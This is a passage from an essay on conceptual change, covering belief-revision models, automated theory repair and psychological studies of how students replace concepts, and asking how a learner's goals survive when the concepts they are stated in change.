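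Thagard accepts that first-order logic can express everything such a network can. The dispute is about whether a learner can get from the old network to the new one by adding and removing sentences piece by piece. Some newer work makes no fundamental distinction between conceptual change and belief revision. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (2026), a graph-based model of cognition, defines conceptual change as its ordinary belief-update operation applied to the parts of the graph that hold theories. There, the operation may add, delete or relabel nodes and links.

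### Revising a network

Bozdag and De Benedetto answer Thagard by keeping the general method of belief revision and applying it to networks. Instead of logical consistency, they require the network to form a *conceptual hierarchy*. Kind-links must be transitive, so that if orcas are whales and whales are mammals, then orcas are mammals. They must also all lead up to a single top kind, by only one route. An orca therefore cannot be both a mammal and a fish unless one of those is a kind of the other. Part-links must meet the same conditions, and rules about a kind pass down to its subkinds.

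A revision then takes four steps:

1. Put the new information on top of the old network, and add any links that transitivity requires. This is the expansion.
2. Find the *maximal hierarchies* in the result, which are the parts that have the required shape and would lose it if the learner put anything more back.
3. Rank them. Those that contain all the new information come first, and the learner's earlier preferences settle the rest of the order.
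4. Keep what the top-ranked hierarchies have in common. If this common part lacks the required shape, repeat the procedure inside it until the result has that shape.

The maximal hierarchies correspond to remainders in AGM, and the fourth step corresponds to partial meet contraction. The repetition has no counterpart in AGM. It is needed because two well-shaped networks can have a badly shaped overlap, whereas the overlap of two consistent belief sets is always consistent. In one of Bozdag and De Benedetto's examples, two hierarchies tie, their overlap has no top, and the learner ends up with no kind-links.

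Their main example shows how much a learner can lose in a revision. A learner believes that orcas are whales and that whales are mammals. It is then told that Bob is an orca and that orcas are fish. (The second part is false, but the model gives new information priority.) After the expansion, orcas come under both mammals and fish, which the required shape does not allow. The only maximal hierarchy that contains all the new information has three links: Bob is an orca, orcas are fish, and Bob is a fish. The learner has to give up "orcas are whales". It also loses "whales are mammals", even though that belief does not conflict with the new information, because a network containing both mammals and fish would have two tops.

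Bozdag and De Benedetto compare this with the loss of knowledge that Kuhn saw in scientific revolutions. They add that a learner could keep the second link if the model no longer required a single top. How much survives therefore depends partly on a stipulation about the shape of networks, which is a weak basis for deciding what a learner should keep caring about.

Most of the AGM postulates have a counterpart in this model, some of them in a weaker form:

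| AGM condition | When revising a network | When contracting a network |
|---|---|---|
| Closure and consistency | The result is always a hierarchy | The result is always a hierarchy |
| Success | Holds if the new information is itself a hierarchy | Holds unless the learner is asked to give up nothing |
| Inclusion | Holds | Holds |
| Vacuity | Holds, apart from changes to the preference ordering | Holds only if the learner starts with a hierarchy |
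| Recovery | Does not apply | Fails |
| Levi identity | Fails | Does not apply |

Extensionality and the postulates about conjunctions have no counterpart in the model, because it does not define when two networks are equivalent and has no operation like "and". Recovery fails because removing one link can force the learner to remove others to restore the network's shape, and putting the first link back does not bring back the others. Given the objections to recovery, this failure matters little.

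Bozdag and De Benedetto use these operations to reproduce the first seven changes on the list above. The additions are revisions, the collapse of kinds is a contraction, and reorganisation is a contraction followed by a revision. Radical conceptual change can therefore follow AGM-like rules, but they concede part of Thagard's point, since they had to replace sets of sentences with networks. They also assume a fixed stock of possible concepts. Adding a concept means taking one from that stock, so the model does not explain how a learner forms a concept that nobody has supplied.

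As in AGM, the postulates leave the preference ordering open. Bozdag and De Benedetto mention several possible criteria, such as how well observation has confirmed each part of the network, whether its concepts are observational or theoretical, and how simple it is. They adopt none, because the choice depends on one's view of how science should work. They also note that Thagard and others would abandon minimal change in science altogether.

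The model leaves out tree-switching, the eighth change, because a switch can leave every link in place. "The orca is a kind of whale" is in the network before and after Darwin. The meaning of "is a kind of" changes from likeness of form to common descent, but the network does not record what its links mean. Bozdag and De Benedetto compare this to changing what "follows from" means in ordinary belief revision.

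This gap is serious for goals. Suppose someone wants to protect whales, and a laboratory builds an animal exactly like a whale from scratch. The animal is a whale if kinds depend on form, but not if they depend on descent. A learner could switch from one principle to the other, changing what its goal covers, without an inspection of its network revealing any change.

### Sometimes there is no smallest change

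Requiring minimal change can cause problems even when revising a single definition. In *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts*, Ozaki and Ribeiro (2026) study this in description logics, which are formal languages for writing the ontologies that computers use. In their terms, *eviction* removes cases from a concept, *reception* adds cases, and *revision* does both at once. The smallest change is obvious in one of their examples, where a zoo visitor who believes that marsupials are koalas and kangaroos reads that Tasmanian devils are marsupials too, and adds them to the definition.

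How to revise a concept is less obvious when the language cannot pick out exactly the right cases. Their formal examples use a single abstract relation, which we can read as "has a child". Suppose a language can say only "has a child", "has a grandchild", "has a great-grandchild" and so on. The learner's concept is "has a great-grandchild", and it has to be revised to include someone who has a child but no grandchildren. The closest available concept is "has a child", which also includes people who have grandchildren but no great-grandchildren, although the revision did not need to include them.

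In another case, there is no closest concept. The learner starts with a concept that covers nothing and must revise it to include someone whose line of descendants never ends. "Has a child" would work, but "has a grandchild" would also work and includes fewer other people, and "has a great-grandchild" includes fewer still. Every concept that works has a narrower one that also works, so there is no smallest change. The case is artificial, and the difficulty depends on the language and on which cases the learner may have to include, but a designer still cannot assume that a nearest concept to the old one always exists.

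### Repairing a theory's vocabulary

*Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (Li, Bundy and Philalithis, 2022) describes the ABC system, software from a group at the University of Edinburgh that changes concepts automatically. The name stands for abduction, belief revision and conceptual change. A user gives the system a theory made of simple rules and facts, and a list of trusted observations, some true and some false. The theory is faulty if it implies a false observation or fails to imply a true one. To repair it, the system breaks a step in the proof of the false observation, or finds the step where the proof of the true one fails and fixes it.

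Some of the system's repairs are ordinary belief revision, such as deleting a rule or adding a condition to one. Others change the theory's *signature*, meaning its predicates, their argument places and its constants. The system can rename a predicate in one rule so that the rule no longer applies to the same things. It can also add or remove an argument place in a predicate, or merge two constants.

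In one example, a theory contains the facts that Lily and Anna are each Victor's mother and a rule that nobody has two mothers. It follows that Lily and Anna are the same person. Under AGM, the learner would give up one of these claims. The learner can instead keep them all by changing the signature so that "mother" has a third place, for the type of mother. Lily becomes Victor's birth mother and Anna his stepmother. The rule against two mothers now covers only birth mothers, but the rule that a mother and her child belong to the same family still covers both women.

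Li and colleagues stress that a learner could not get this result by deleting the two-place "mother" and then adding a three-place one, because the deletion would also remove every fact about who is whose mother. Bozdag and De Benedetto reject the Levi identity on similar grounds. A learner that thinks orcas are fish might have to give up useful rules about fish before it could accept that orcas are mammals, and adding the new link would not restore those rules. Ozaki and Ribeiro likewise show that revising a concept does not reduce to eviction followed by reception. The reasons differ, but each result counts against changing a concept by contraction followed by expansion. A learner with goals has a further reason to avoid this, because deleting "family" before it has the two successor concepts would also delete whatever it wanted for its family.

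Most faults have many possible repairs, so the system needs a ranking. Li and colleagues calculate one from the theory itself, where Gärdenfors's ordering had to come from the learner. They draw a graph with one node for each predicate and an arrow from each condition of a rule to its conclusion. The distance pd(*p*) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from *p* to any predicate that appears in the trusted observations, and pd_max is the largest finite distance in the theory. The *signature entrenchment* of *p* is then

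e(*p*) = 1 − pd(*p*) / (pd_max + 1)

A predicate that appears in the observations has a distance of 0 and a score of 1. A predicate with no path to any of them scores 1/(pd_max + 2), which is always the lowest score. The system gives priority to changing the least entrenched predicate in the faulty proof, because changing a predicate close to the observations would disrupt more of the proofs that support the observations.

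### Birds, penguins and husbands

Li and colleagues apply this to a standard puzzle. The theory has five rules: birds fly, birds have feathers, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and seagulls are birds. According to the observations, Tweety is a penguin, Jonathan is a seagull, both have feathers, and only Jonathan flies. But the theory implies that Tweety flies too.

The faulty proof runs from "penguin" through "bird" to "fly". "Penguin" and "fly" appear in the observations, so each scores 1. "Bird" does not, and it is one arrow away from "fly". Since no finite distance in the theory is greater than 1,

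e(bird) = 1 − 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5

("Wings" leads to no observations and scores only 1/3, but the proof does not use it.) The system therefore splits "bird". A new predicate, "birdFlying", takes over the rule about flying, while "bird" keeps the rules about feathers and wings. Seagulls come under both predicates and penguins only under "bird". Another repair splits "fly", so that birds in general "fly abnormally" and seagulls simply fly. This repair fits the observations equally well but ranks lower, and Li and colleagues consider it wrong because penguins do not fly in any sense.

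Another of their theories contains the rules that anyone who had a husband is a married woman, and that a married woman is not divorced. Leticia had a husband, and Flor has one. The theory therefore implies that Leticia is not divorced, which is false according to the observations. "Had a husband" is two arrows from "not divorced" and scores 0.33, "married woman" scores 0.67, and "not divorced" scores 1. The system changes "had a husband" because it has the lowest score, so the first rule then applies to anyone who *has* a husband.

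Argument places get a separate score, equal to the number of different things that can fill them. In the theory about mothers, three people can fill the place for the mother and three can fill the place for the child, but only two types can fill the place for the type of mother. If the system had to drop a place, it would drop the one for the type.

The evidence that the ranking finds good repairs is weak. Li and colleagues tested it on a few small theories adapted from the literature on knowledge representation. They hypothesised that it would favour the repairs people find most intuitive, but they did not test this with human judges, which they name as their most pressing next step. The system also treats its observations as certain, and it cannot compare the score of a predicate with the score of an argument place. *Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (2025), which presents a different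 repair method, says that an earlier version of ABC "does not always produce effective repairs".

*Representational change is integral to reasoning* (Bundy and Li, 2023) describes a theory that implies that Bruce, a European swan, is white, when observation shows that Bruce is black. The ABC system finds 39 ways to repair the theory. The repair Bundy and Li find most natural gives "European" a second argument, because the word could refer to a European variety of swan or to a swan that lives in Europe, perhaps in a zoo. But the system labels the two senses only "normal" and "abnormal", and a human has to interpret them because it cannot give a new constant a meaning.

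### Theories as spaces

Gärdenfors and the philosopher Frank Zenker approach conceptual change in a way that does not depend on sentences. As Zenker and Gärdenfors (2014), in *Communication, Rationality, and Conceptual Changes in Scientific Theories*, put it, they treat the conceptual frameworks of science as spatial structures instead of linguistic ones. A *conceptual space* has a dimension for each basic quality, such as mass or hue. Each object is a point in the space, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects. Masterton, Zenker and Gärdenfors (2017), in *Using conceptual spaces to exhibit conceptual continuity through scientific theory change*, rank five types of change from the mildest to the most severe:

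| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding or dropping a special law | A version of mechanics in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |
| A change in a dimension's importance | Energy became central to classical mechanics through the work of Lagrange and Hamilton |
| A change in geometry | Before mechanical clocks, the time from sunrise to sunset always had twelve hours, so the length of an hour varied with the season |
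| Joining or separating dimensions | Relativity joins space and time into space-time |
| Adding or deleting a dimension | Electrodynamics adds charge, and thermodynamics drops caloric, the supposed fluid of heat |

The first two types leave the framework intact. Masterton and colleagues suggest a possible sixth type, in which measuring one quality interferes with measuring another, as with position and momentum in quantum mechanics. Their analysis leads them to doubt the common view that classical mechanics is conceptually closer to special relativity than to quantum mechanics. If they are right, the move to quantum physics in de Blanc's example preserves more of the old concepts than the disappearance of classical atoms suggests.

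However, the severity of a change to a framework is a poor guide to its effect on a goal. Deleting a dimension is the most severe type, yet caloric turned out to coincide with energy, so a household that wanted to lose as little caloric as possible could pursue the same goal under another name. The change in the length of an hour ranks only third, but it altered what a labourer owed if he had agreed to work for six hours of daylight. He owed half the daylight in every season under the old system, and owes a fixed length of time under the new one, which in June is a considerably different amount of work.

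### Which successor inherits "protect birds"?

Suppose the learner with the bird theory also has the goal "protect birds". Before the repair, the goal covers both Tweety and Jonathan. Afterwards, it could refer to "bird", which still covers both animals, or to "birdFlying", which covers only Jonathan. The entrenchment formula does not decide between them, because "bird" is one arrow from "feathered" and "birdFlying" is one arrow from "fly", so each scores 0.5.

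The word "bird" is an unreliable guide to where the goal should go, because which successor concept keeps the word depends on the repair. Bundy and Li report that ABC also finds a repair of this theory in which "bird" comes to mean only birds that do not fly, and a new predicate covers those that do. Under that repair, a learner that kept the words "protect birds" would stop protecting Jonathan. In another repair, "bird" gains a second argument place for "normal" or "abnormal", and the goal is incomplete until someone specifies whether it covers normal birds, abnormal birds or both.

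All three repairs fit the observations, and after each one the learner can still describe exactly the animals it used to call birds. The problem is that its new theory gives it no reason to choose one candidate goal over the others. This is not incommensurability in Strößner's sense, because the learner can express every candidate.

A small change to the theory breaks the tie, but for the wrong reason. Suppose the learner, after the split, replaces the rule that birds have feathers with two rules: birds have feather follicles, and animals with feather follicles have feathers. "Bird" is now two arrows from the nearest observed predicate, so its score falls to 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. "BirdFlying" is still one arrow away, and its score rises to 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If the goal followed the more entrenched successor, it would now follow "BirdFlying", and the learner would stop protecting penguins because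 it had learned more anatomy.

Writing the goal into the original theory does not help either. Suppose the learner adds the rule "if something is a bird, protect it". "Protect" appears in none of the observations and leads to none of them, so it scores 1/3, the same as "wings" and lower than "bird". The formula measures how closely a predicate is tied to the predictions the learner trusts, and those predictions do not depend on what the learner wants. The score for argument places has the same limitation. The difference between a birth mother and a stepmother ranks low because the place has only two possible values, even if an inheritance depends on it.

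Entrenchment can still rule out some candidates. If a concept has no connection to anything observable, the learner cannot tell whether a goal stated in it has been achieved. Both successors of "bird" are connected to something observable, so the learner needs another reason to choose between them.

Mathematicians face a similar choice when they refine a definition, and they often choose based on their purpose. Bundy and Li recall the philosopher Imre Lakatos's reconstruction of the debate over Euler's formula, which states that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. This is a counterexample if a polyhedron is defined as a solid, but if it is defined as a surface, the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each gives 2. Someone who wants to keep the formula has a reason to prefer the second definition.

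A learner could give its theory a comparable purpose by adding verdicts about particular cases. If "protect Tweety" and "protect Jonathan" were both on the list of trusted truths, a successful repair would have to preserve both. If "bird" no longer covered the birds that fly, the system would need to copy the rule about protection to the new predicate, as it already does with the rule about feathers. But the verdicts would then determine which repair is chosen, and the learner would have to get them from outside its theory of birds. Two people could accept every sentence of that theory and still disagree about Tweety if one protects birds for the pleasure of watching them fly and the other wants to spare animals from harm.

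## Do students replace their concepts at once or piece by piece?

Before the ABC system makes a repair, the learner has the concept "bird". Afterwards, the learner has "bird" and "birdFlying". If people learn like this too, a goal stated in the old concept needs a successor at a definite moment. If they change their concepts one idea at a time, over months or years, they must keep pursuing the goal while its concept is partly old and partly new.

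Psychologists and education researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether students replace their concepts at once or piece by piece, mostly in studies of how students learn science. They often mix up how different the learner's concepts are at the end, how long the change takes, and whether the learner's original ideas formed a coherent system. For example, a learner's concepts can end up drastically different even if the change takes years.

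### Learning as a scientific revolution

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, modelled learning on the history of science. Kuhn had distinguished normal science, in which researchers work within shared basic commitments, from revolutions, in which they replace those commitments. Posner and colleagues see a similar pattern in students. In *assimilation*, a student uses existing concepts to deal with something new. In *accommodation*, the student has to replace or reorganise central concepts. They propose four conditions that most cases of accommodation share:

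1. *Dissatisfaction*: the learner has met puzzles that the existing concepts do not solve, and has lost faith that they ever will.
2. *Intelligibility*: the learner can grasp the new concept well enough to explore what it would mean.
3. *Plausibility*: the new concept looks able to solve the old one's problems and fits the learner's other beliefs.
4. *Fruitfulness*: the new concept promises to open up further questions.

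Which new concept a student adopts depends on what Posner and colleagues call the student's *conceptual ecology*. This includes the particular failures of the old idea, the analogies available to the student, and the student's standards for a good explanation. Einstein gave up absolute time partly out of a commitment to logical simplicity. If relativity requires that commitment, a student who lacks it has no rational basis for the change and can only accept the theory on the textbook's authority. As with entrenchment, the outcome depends partly on priorities the learner had before seeing the evidence.

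To illustrate the model, Posner and colleagues interviewed several instructors and students who had finished a unit on special relativity in an introductory college physics course. Each person thought aloud while solving two problems, one about a clock that works by light and one about synchronising distant clocks. A student they call CP read the derivation showing that two clocks would disagree, but still held that time passes at one rate everywhere. CP explained the result away by comparing time to potential energy, whose value depends on the choice of zero point. SL, a tutor on the course, accepted that a moving rod looks shorter but thought that someone travelling with it has "a little more right to say what is really happening". Both had fitted relativity into the Newtonian concepts it replaces.

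These interviews illustrate the four conditions but do not test them, because Posner and colleagues quote individuals without counting how many people met each condition. Despite the comparison with revolutions, they expected accommodation to be "a gradual and piecemeal affair", with false starts and frequent reversals. A student might accept Einstein's two postulates, discover what they imply about time, and then become less committed to the postulates.

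Carey argues that children restructure whole theories as they come to group animals and plants together as living things, but she also saw a difficulty in teaching such a change. People understand a text by relating it to *schemata*, general patterns of knowledge they already have. A reader can make sense of an obscure passage about a serenade by recalling what a serenade is. But Carey (1986) points out in *Cognitive science and science education* that a science student has no such pattern to recall, because the lesson has to supply it. If students can understand a new theory only through their old concepts, it is hard to see how they could replace them all at once.

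### What correction can achieve

Students can correct some misconceptions easily. Chi reports a study by de Leeuw of eighth-grade students learning about blood circulation. Twelve of them held a total of 31 stable false beliefs, such as that all blood vessels have valves. After reading a text that directly refuted these beliefs, the students corrected 71% of them. Students could also revise such beliefs when the text gave the correct information without mentioning the error.

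Texts that state a misconception and then deny it, called *refutation texts*, have generally worked well. In 2022, Schroeder and Kucera pooled experiments that compared them with other texts and found an average advantage of about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so the average reader of a refutation text did better than roughly two thirds of the other readers. The effect is useful, but many students evidently keep the misconception.

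Enough corrections can produce a new *mental model*, an organised set of beliefs that a person can use to make predictions. About half the students in Chi's studies began with a "single-loop" model, in which blood goes to the heart for oxygen, then round the body and back. In the correct model, a separate loop takes the blood to the lungs. Eight students with the single-loop model explained a passage about the circulation to themselves as they read it, and five ended with the correct model.

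Which facts a student knew mattered more than how many. Students with the single-loop model held from 5 to 35 correct beliefs about the circulation. In *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, Chi (2013) traces the model to a few core assumptions, including that the heart oxygenates the blood. A student who assumes this can read that the heart pumps blood to the lungs and notice no conflict, because they suppose the blood is delivering oxygen there, as it does to the rest of the body.

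In other cases, a learner makes one correction after another but keeps the same core assumptions. Chi describes an experiment by Law and Ogborn in which students wrote their ideas about motion as rules in the programming language Prolog and then ran the program. One student assumed that every motion has a source that supplies its force. She wrote a rule that gravity causes an object's motion if no other external force is acting, and expected the program to name gravity as the cause of an apple's fall. It did not, because she had also listed weight and air currents as external forces. She rewrote the rule twice and patched several others, but she never questioned her original assumption, so her concept of force stayed the same.

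### From thing to process

Chi attributes such cases to the same category mistake as the belief that ice sends coldness into a drink. Students tend to treat heat, force, light and electric current as things that an object can contain or use up. Telling a student that ice contains no cold substance doesn't help much, because the student will still wonder what other substance it contains.

Slotta and Chi (1996), in *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes*, tested teaching the category before the physics as a remedy. This also offers a way round Carey's paradox, since it gives students the missing pattern in advance. The participants were 22 undergraduates who had taken no science at university. In the first of two sessions of about two hours each, the training group read some 25 pages about "equilibration processes" and watched simulations of expanding air and diffusing liquid. They learned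 that these processes have no clear chain of cause and effect and no beginning or end, that their parts tend towards an equilibrium, and that the overall effect comes from many small events happening independently and at the same time. The training did not mention electricity. The control group read an ordinary text about gases and fluids.

In the second session, both groups studied the same textbook passages on electricity, from which Slotta and Chi had removed the usual comparison between current and flowing water. Before the training and again at the end, the students answered eight questions about simple circuits, such as whether adding another bulb would dim the first, and explained their answers.

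Slotta and Chi scored the students' explanations by looking for six ways of treating current as a substance, such as saying that it moves, gets absorbed or gets used up, and six ways of treating it as a process, such as saying that it is uniform or acts across the whole circuit at once. Each counted at most once per explanation. At the start, both groups talked about current almost entirely as a substance. By the end, the training group mostly described a process, while the control group had hardly changed. The training group's scores on the questions rose by 29%, compared with 8% for the control group, and the difference was statistically significant.

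The explanations are weaker evidence than the answers. The training introduced equilibrium and simultaneous events, which Slotta and Chi then counted, among other things, in the explanations, so some students may only have learned to talk that way. The improvement in answers is harder to explain like that. But the study was small, the final test came straight after the reading, and nearly all the change came from students who had done well on a test of the training material. Those students may have been better learners. A longer article from 2006 reports the same work, not a replication, as Slotta explains on a page published by SERC (2010), a science education centre at Carleton College.

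Chi later decided that the contrast between things and processes was not enough, because most students already know that heat moving from a warm cup to a cold hand is a process. On the revised account, they mistake it for a *direct* process, in which an identifiable agent causes the result, when it is actually *emergent*, meaning that the result comes from many similar interactions at once. Aeroplanes fly in a V because the lead pilot tells the others where to go, whereas geese form a V because each goose looks for the place with the least air resistance. Heat transfer is like the geese's V in that it results from many interactions, as fast molecules bump into slower ones and speed them up, without any "hot molecules" having to travel from the cup to the hand.

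Others reject the idea of a barrier between the categories. In 2010, Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish gave examples from everyday life, classrooms and professional physics in which both novices and experts move between talking about things and talking about processes, often productively. They argued that teaching students to use only one category could deprive them of flexibility that experts need. Scherr Energy Project (2011), a physics education blog, also disputes the claim that novices are worse off for treating heat, light and current as matter-like.

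The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In an earlier study that Slotta and Chi cite, experts described current predominantly as a process, so they may sometimes have described it as a substance. Examples of experts switching category show that expertise does not require a rigid boundary between the categories, but they don't show that a novice who only thinks of current as a substance has the same flexibility.

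### Small theories or loose fragments?

If students' early ideas form a theory, replacing them means replacing a system. The best-known evidence that they form a theory comes from interviews about the shape of the earth. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, asked sixty children aged six to eleven 48 questions each, according to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*. They then looked for a single picture of the earth that would fit all of a child's answers.

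Most of the children fitted one of a few models. Some thought the earth was flat. Others compromised between a flat earth and what adults had told them, with models such as a hollow sphere with people living inside it, or two earths, a flat one that we live on and a round one in the sky. Vosniadou and Brewer attribute these compromises to *presuppositions*, basic assumptions that shape how children interpret what they see and hear. *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994) gives the example that unsupported objects fall. A child who assumes this would expect people on the underside of a ball to fall off, and so has a good reason to put them inside it. In *Capturing and modeling the process of conceptual change*, Vosniadou describes these assumptions as part of a "framework theory" of physics that children form in infancy, and argues that conceptual change is hardest when it requires revising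 that framework.

In this account, too, the change is both large and slow. Children come to think of the earth as a sphere only after gradually reinterpreting the presuppositions behind their earlier models. Of the 20 fifth graders, 12 had the correct model. But Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed different children at each age, so they inferred the order of the steps rather than observing any one child move from a flat earth to a hollow one and then to a sphere.

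Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) describe a rival account, in which children start with no theory of the earth and collect pieces of knowledge from the people around them. The summary *Understanding the earth* lists studies from six countries, including Britain, Estonia and Australia, that re-examined the question with different methods. These researchers have generally found that young children know more of the scientific view, and hold fewer consistent misconceptions, than the original interviews suggested. The change of method probably explains part of the difference. A child asked to draw the earth may not know what sort of drawing the interviewer wants, while a child choosing among ready-made models may pick the sphere without being able to explain how people stay on it.

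The physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa takes the fragmentary view furthest. DiSessa argues that people's everyday understanding of physics consists of a great many small intuitions, such as that more effort produces more effect, or that motion naturally dies away. Each seems too obvious to need explaining, and different situations trigger different ones. A student who says that a thrown ball runs out of force may say something quite different about a book on a table, without having a theory that covers both. On this view, students learn physics largely by finding out where each intuition applies and connecting their intuitions better, and they need to discard few of them.

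Researchers on the two sides disagreed about how consistent children's idea of force is. In 2002, Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou asked Greek children about the forces on objects in a series of drawings, and found that most of them consistently used one of a few meanings. For example, some thought that force is a property of big or heavy objects, and others that objects acquire it when they move. Two years later, diSessa, Nicole Gillespie and Jennifer Esterly put similar questions to American students and could not reproduce this consistency. When the researchers asked about a wider range of situations, the students' answers changed with details that the original meanings did not cover. The researchers concluded that students' ideas are neither random nor strongly systematic.

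Early on, researchers also called students' ideas theories because they resemble those of medieval scientists. In 2005, Chi gave the example of Jean Buridan's fourteenth-century impetus theory, which is similar to what many students believe about motion. But Buridan deliberately worked his ideas into a theory, and a student can hold several of them without having connected them.

How coherent a student's ideas are probably depends on the topic. Blood circulation is a single system with a few parts, so a wrong assumption about where oxygen enters affects a student's understanding of the whole system. People meet pushes, pulls and weights in many unrelated situations and have little reason to make their ideas about them consistent. This would explain why the evidence for coherent models is stronger for blood circulation than for force, though nobody in this dispute has compared the two topics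 using the same method.

### Does contradiction drive the change?

In Posner and colleagues' model, change begins with dissatisfaction, and many later studies asked why students keep their misconceptions when the evidence contradicts them. Ohlsson (2013) argues in *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation* that this question rests on a mistake. He says the principle that people ought to base their beliefs on evidence, and revise them when new evidence conflicts with them, is a norm that researchers took for a rough description of how minds work. When they found that students did not live up to it, they spent decades explaining why. Ohlsson compares these researchers to the astronomers who decided that planets ought to move in perfect circles and then spent two thousand years explaining why the planets seemed not to.

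Ohlsson suggests that people form most of their general beliefs by accepting what a trusted source tells them or by deriving them from beliefs they already hold. What decides whether they go on using a belief is its *cognitive utility*, a running measure of how well it has served them in action. (This is a score for beliefs, unlike a utility function, which scores states or outcomes.) Ohlsson borrows the mathematics from ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of human cognition. In simplified form, the probability of using belief *i* is its share of the total utility of all the beliefs that apply:

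P(*i*) = *u*(*i*) / Σ *u*(*j*)

After each use, its utility moves part of the way towards the reward *R* that the action brought, at a rate α:

new *u*(*i*) = old *u*(*i*) + α [*R* − old *u*(*i*)]

Suppose an old belief has a utility of 0.6 and a new one 0.2, and the learner uses the new belief a quarter of the time. If α is 0.1 and each use of the new belief earns a reward of 1, one success raises its utility to 0.28, and seven raise it above the old belief's, even if the old belief never fails. On this account, change is gradual and driven by success, and the two beliefs can coexist because having one useful belief does not rule out having another.

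A belief can also be useful without being true. Buridan thought that an object stays in motion only if something keeps applying force to it. Newton's physics contradicts this, but the belief is still useful to anyone pushing a cart along a road, because friction will stop the cart unless they keep pushing.

Under this proposal, a new belief that starts with a utility of zero would never get used and so could never gain any utility. Ohlsson mentions several possible fixes but doesn't settle on one. The claim that people rarely base general beliefs on evidence rests on what Ohlsson calls informal observations, such as how people form opinions about economic policy. The refutation studies support part of the account, since their readers accepted what a trusted source told them. But de Leeuw's students corrected most of their false beliefs after reading a single text, which is hard to reconcile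 with a rule that strengthens beliefs only through repeated successful use.

Ohlsson's distinction between norms and descriptions also limits what these studies can show about how goals should be revised. The AGM postulates are norms, so a student who violates them is not a counterexample, and a habit that students have is not necessarily a good policy for revising values. Cognitive utility could not supply such a policy either, because applying it requires knowing which outcomes count as successes, and a learner that is revising the concept in which its goal is stated is uncertain about that.

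### Translating a goal once or many times

None of these researchers studied what happened to their students' goals, so the consequences for value concepts are a matter of inference.

If a learner replaced a whole theory at once, it could use the complete old and new theories to look for successors to its value concepts. It would need to translate those concepts only once. The translation might go badly wrong, but it would happen at a known time, and the learner or its designers could check the result.

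A learner whose concepts change piece by piece has to translate its goals at each step, before it knows what the next step will be. For example, many novices think that the first bulb in a circuit uses up some of the current. A novice with several lamps wired in a row might aim to give the reading lamp the most current, and so put it nearest the battery. A lesson then explains that the current is the same all the way round such a circuit. Since no lamp can have more than another, the novice drops the goal. A later lesson explains that the lamps can still differ in brightness because they differ in resistance, but by then the novice has no goal to translate. Someone who took both lessons together could have changed the goal directly from current to brightness. Most people would avoid this problem by remembering that they wanted to read, but a learner that had stored only the goal about current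 would not.

Small errors can also add up. If a goal were translated fifty times, with an independent 2% chance each time of changing what it covers, and no error corrected another, it would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of coming through unchanged. The real figures are unknown, and this calculation leaves out an advantage of small steps. Most of the learner's concepts are still familiar at each step, so it is easier to see what a proposed translation would change.

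If diSessa is right, a goal may need translating in some situations but not in others. A person can think of heat as a substance when buying a vacuum flask and as molecular motion when reading about gases, and the goal "keep the heat in" might still work well for the flask. Which concept had replaced "heat" in that person's goals would then depend on the situation.

SL's case suggests that a learner may not know that its goal needs translating. Someone who wants two distant clocks to show the same time for all observers, whatever their speed, wants something that relativity rules out. Yet the goal still seems to make sense to a person who accepts the theory but thinks of its effects as distortions of perception. It would be better to ask such a learner what it would do in particular cases, and to compare its answers with those it gave before the change, than to ask whether it has adopted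 the new theory. The second question would not reveal the problem, because the learner does accept the theory.

The same comparison would help with accumulating errors. If a learner kept the original statement of its goal, it could check each new version against that statement as well as against the previous version, and so notice gradual drift. But this works only if the learner can still understand the original statement, so it must be able to use the old concept after learning the new one.

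## Do old concepts disappear once the new ones are learned?

Both the radical and the piecemeal accounts of learning leave open whether people can still use an old concept after they learn the new one. Someone who learns that plants are alive may replace the childhood concept of life, in which being alive means moving about, or may keep it and learn when not to use it. Psychologists have tested whether adults who reject the old concept still have it, usually by asking them to answer questions quickly.

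### Fish, coral and the sun

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements about nature true or false as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements came in matched groups of four. "Fish are alive" is true and "rocks are alive" is false under both a young child's theory and the scientific one. "Coral is alive" is true only under the scientific theory, and "the sun is alive" is true only under the child's. If learning biology erases the child's theory, the statements about coral and the sun should be no harder to judge than those about fish and rocks.

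The students found the conflicting statements harder in all ten subjects, which ranged from fractions to evolution. In physiology, the subject that includes these examples, they judged 94% of the statements correctly when the two theories agreed and 71% when they conflicted. They were also slower on the conflicting statements in every subject, by 0.1 to 0.6 seconds on answers that took about three or four seconds. The delay was statistically significant in eight of the ten subjects.

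Some of the mistakes probably reflect ignorance. In the five subjects that people tend to learn latest, including evolution and mechanics, the students got only 57% of the conflicting statements right, barely better than guessing, so many of them may never have given up the earlier theory. The delay is better evidence that old concepts survive, because it remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers.

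The delay does not fade with age. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, used the same method with 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The older adults were as accurate as the students, but their delay averaged 0.69 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the students. Older people answer everything more slowly, but that does not explain the whole difference, because the delay added about 10% to the students' response times and about 15% to the older adults'.

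Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, found the same pattern in 134 undergraduates using a new set of statements about life and matter. They report effect size as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation a factor explains once other factors are set aside. It was 0.79 for accuracy and 0.70 for speed, compared with 0.86 and 0.59 in Shtulman and Harrington's study. These values are very large, but they reflect how consistently people show the delay, which lasts only a fraction of a second.

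### People who know the science best

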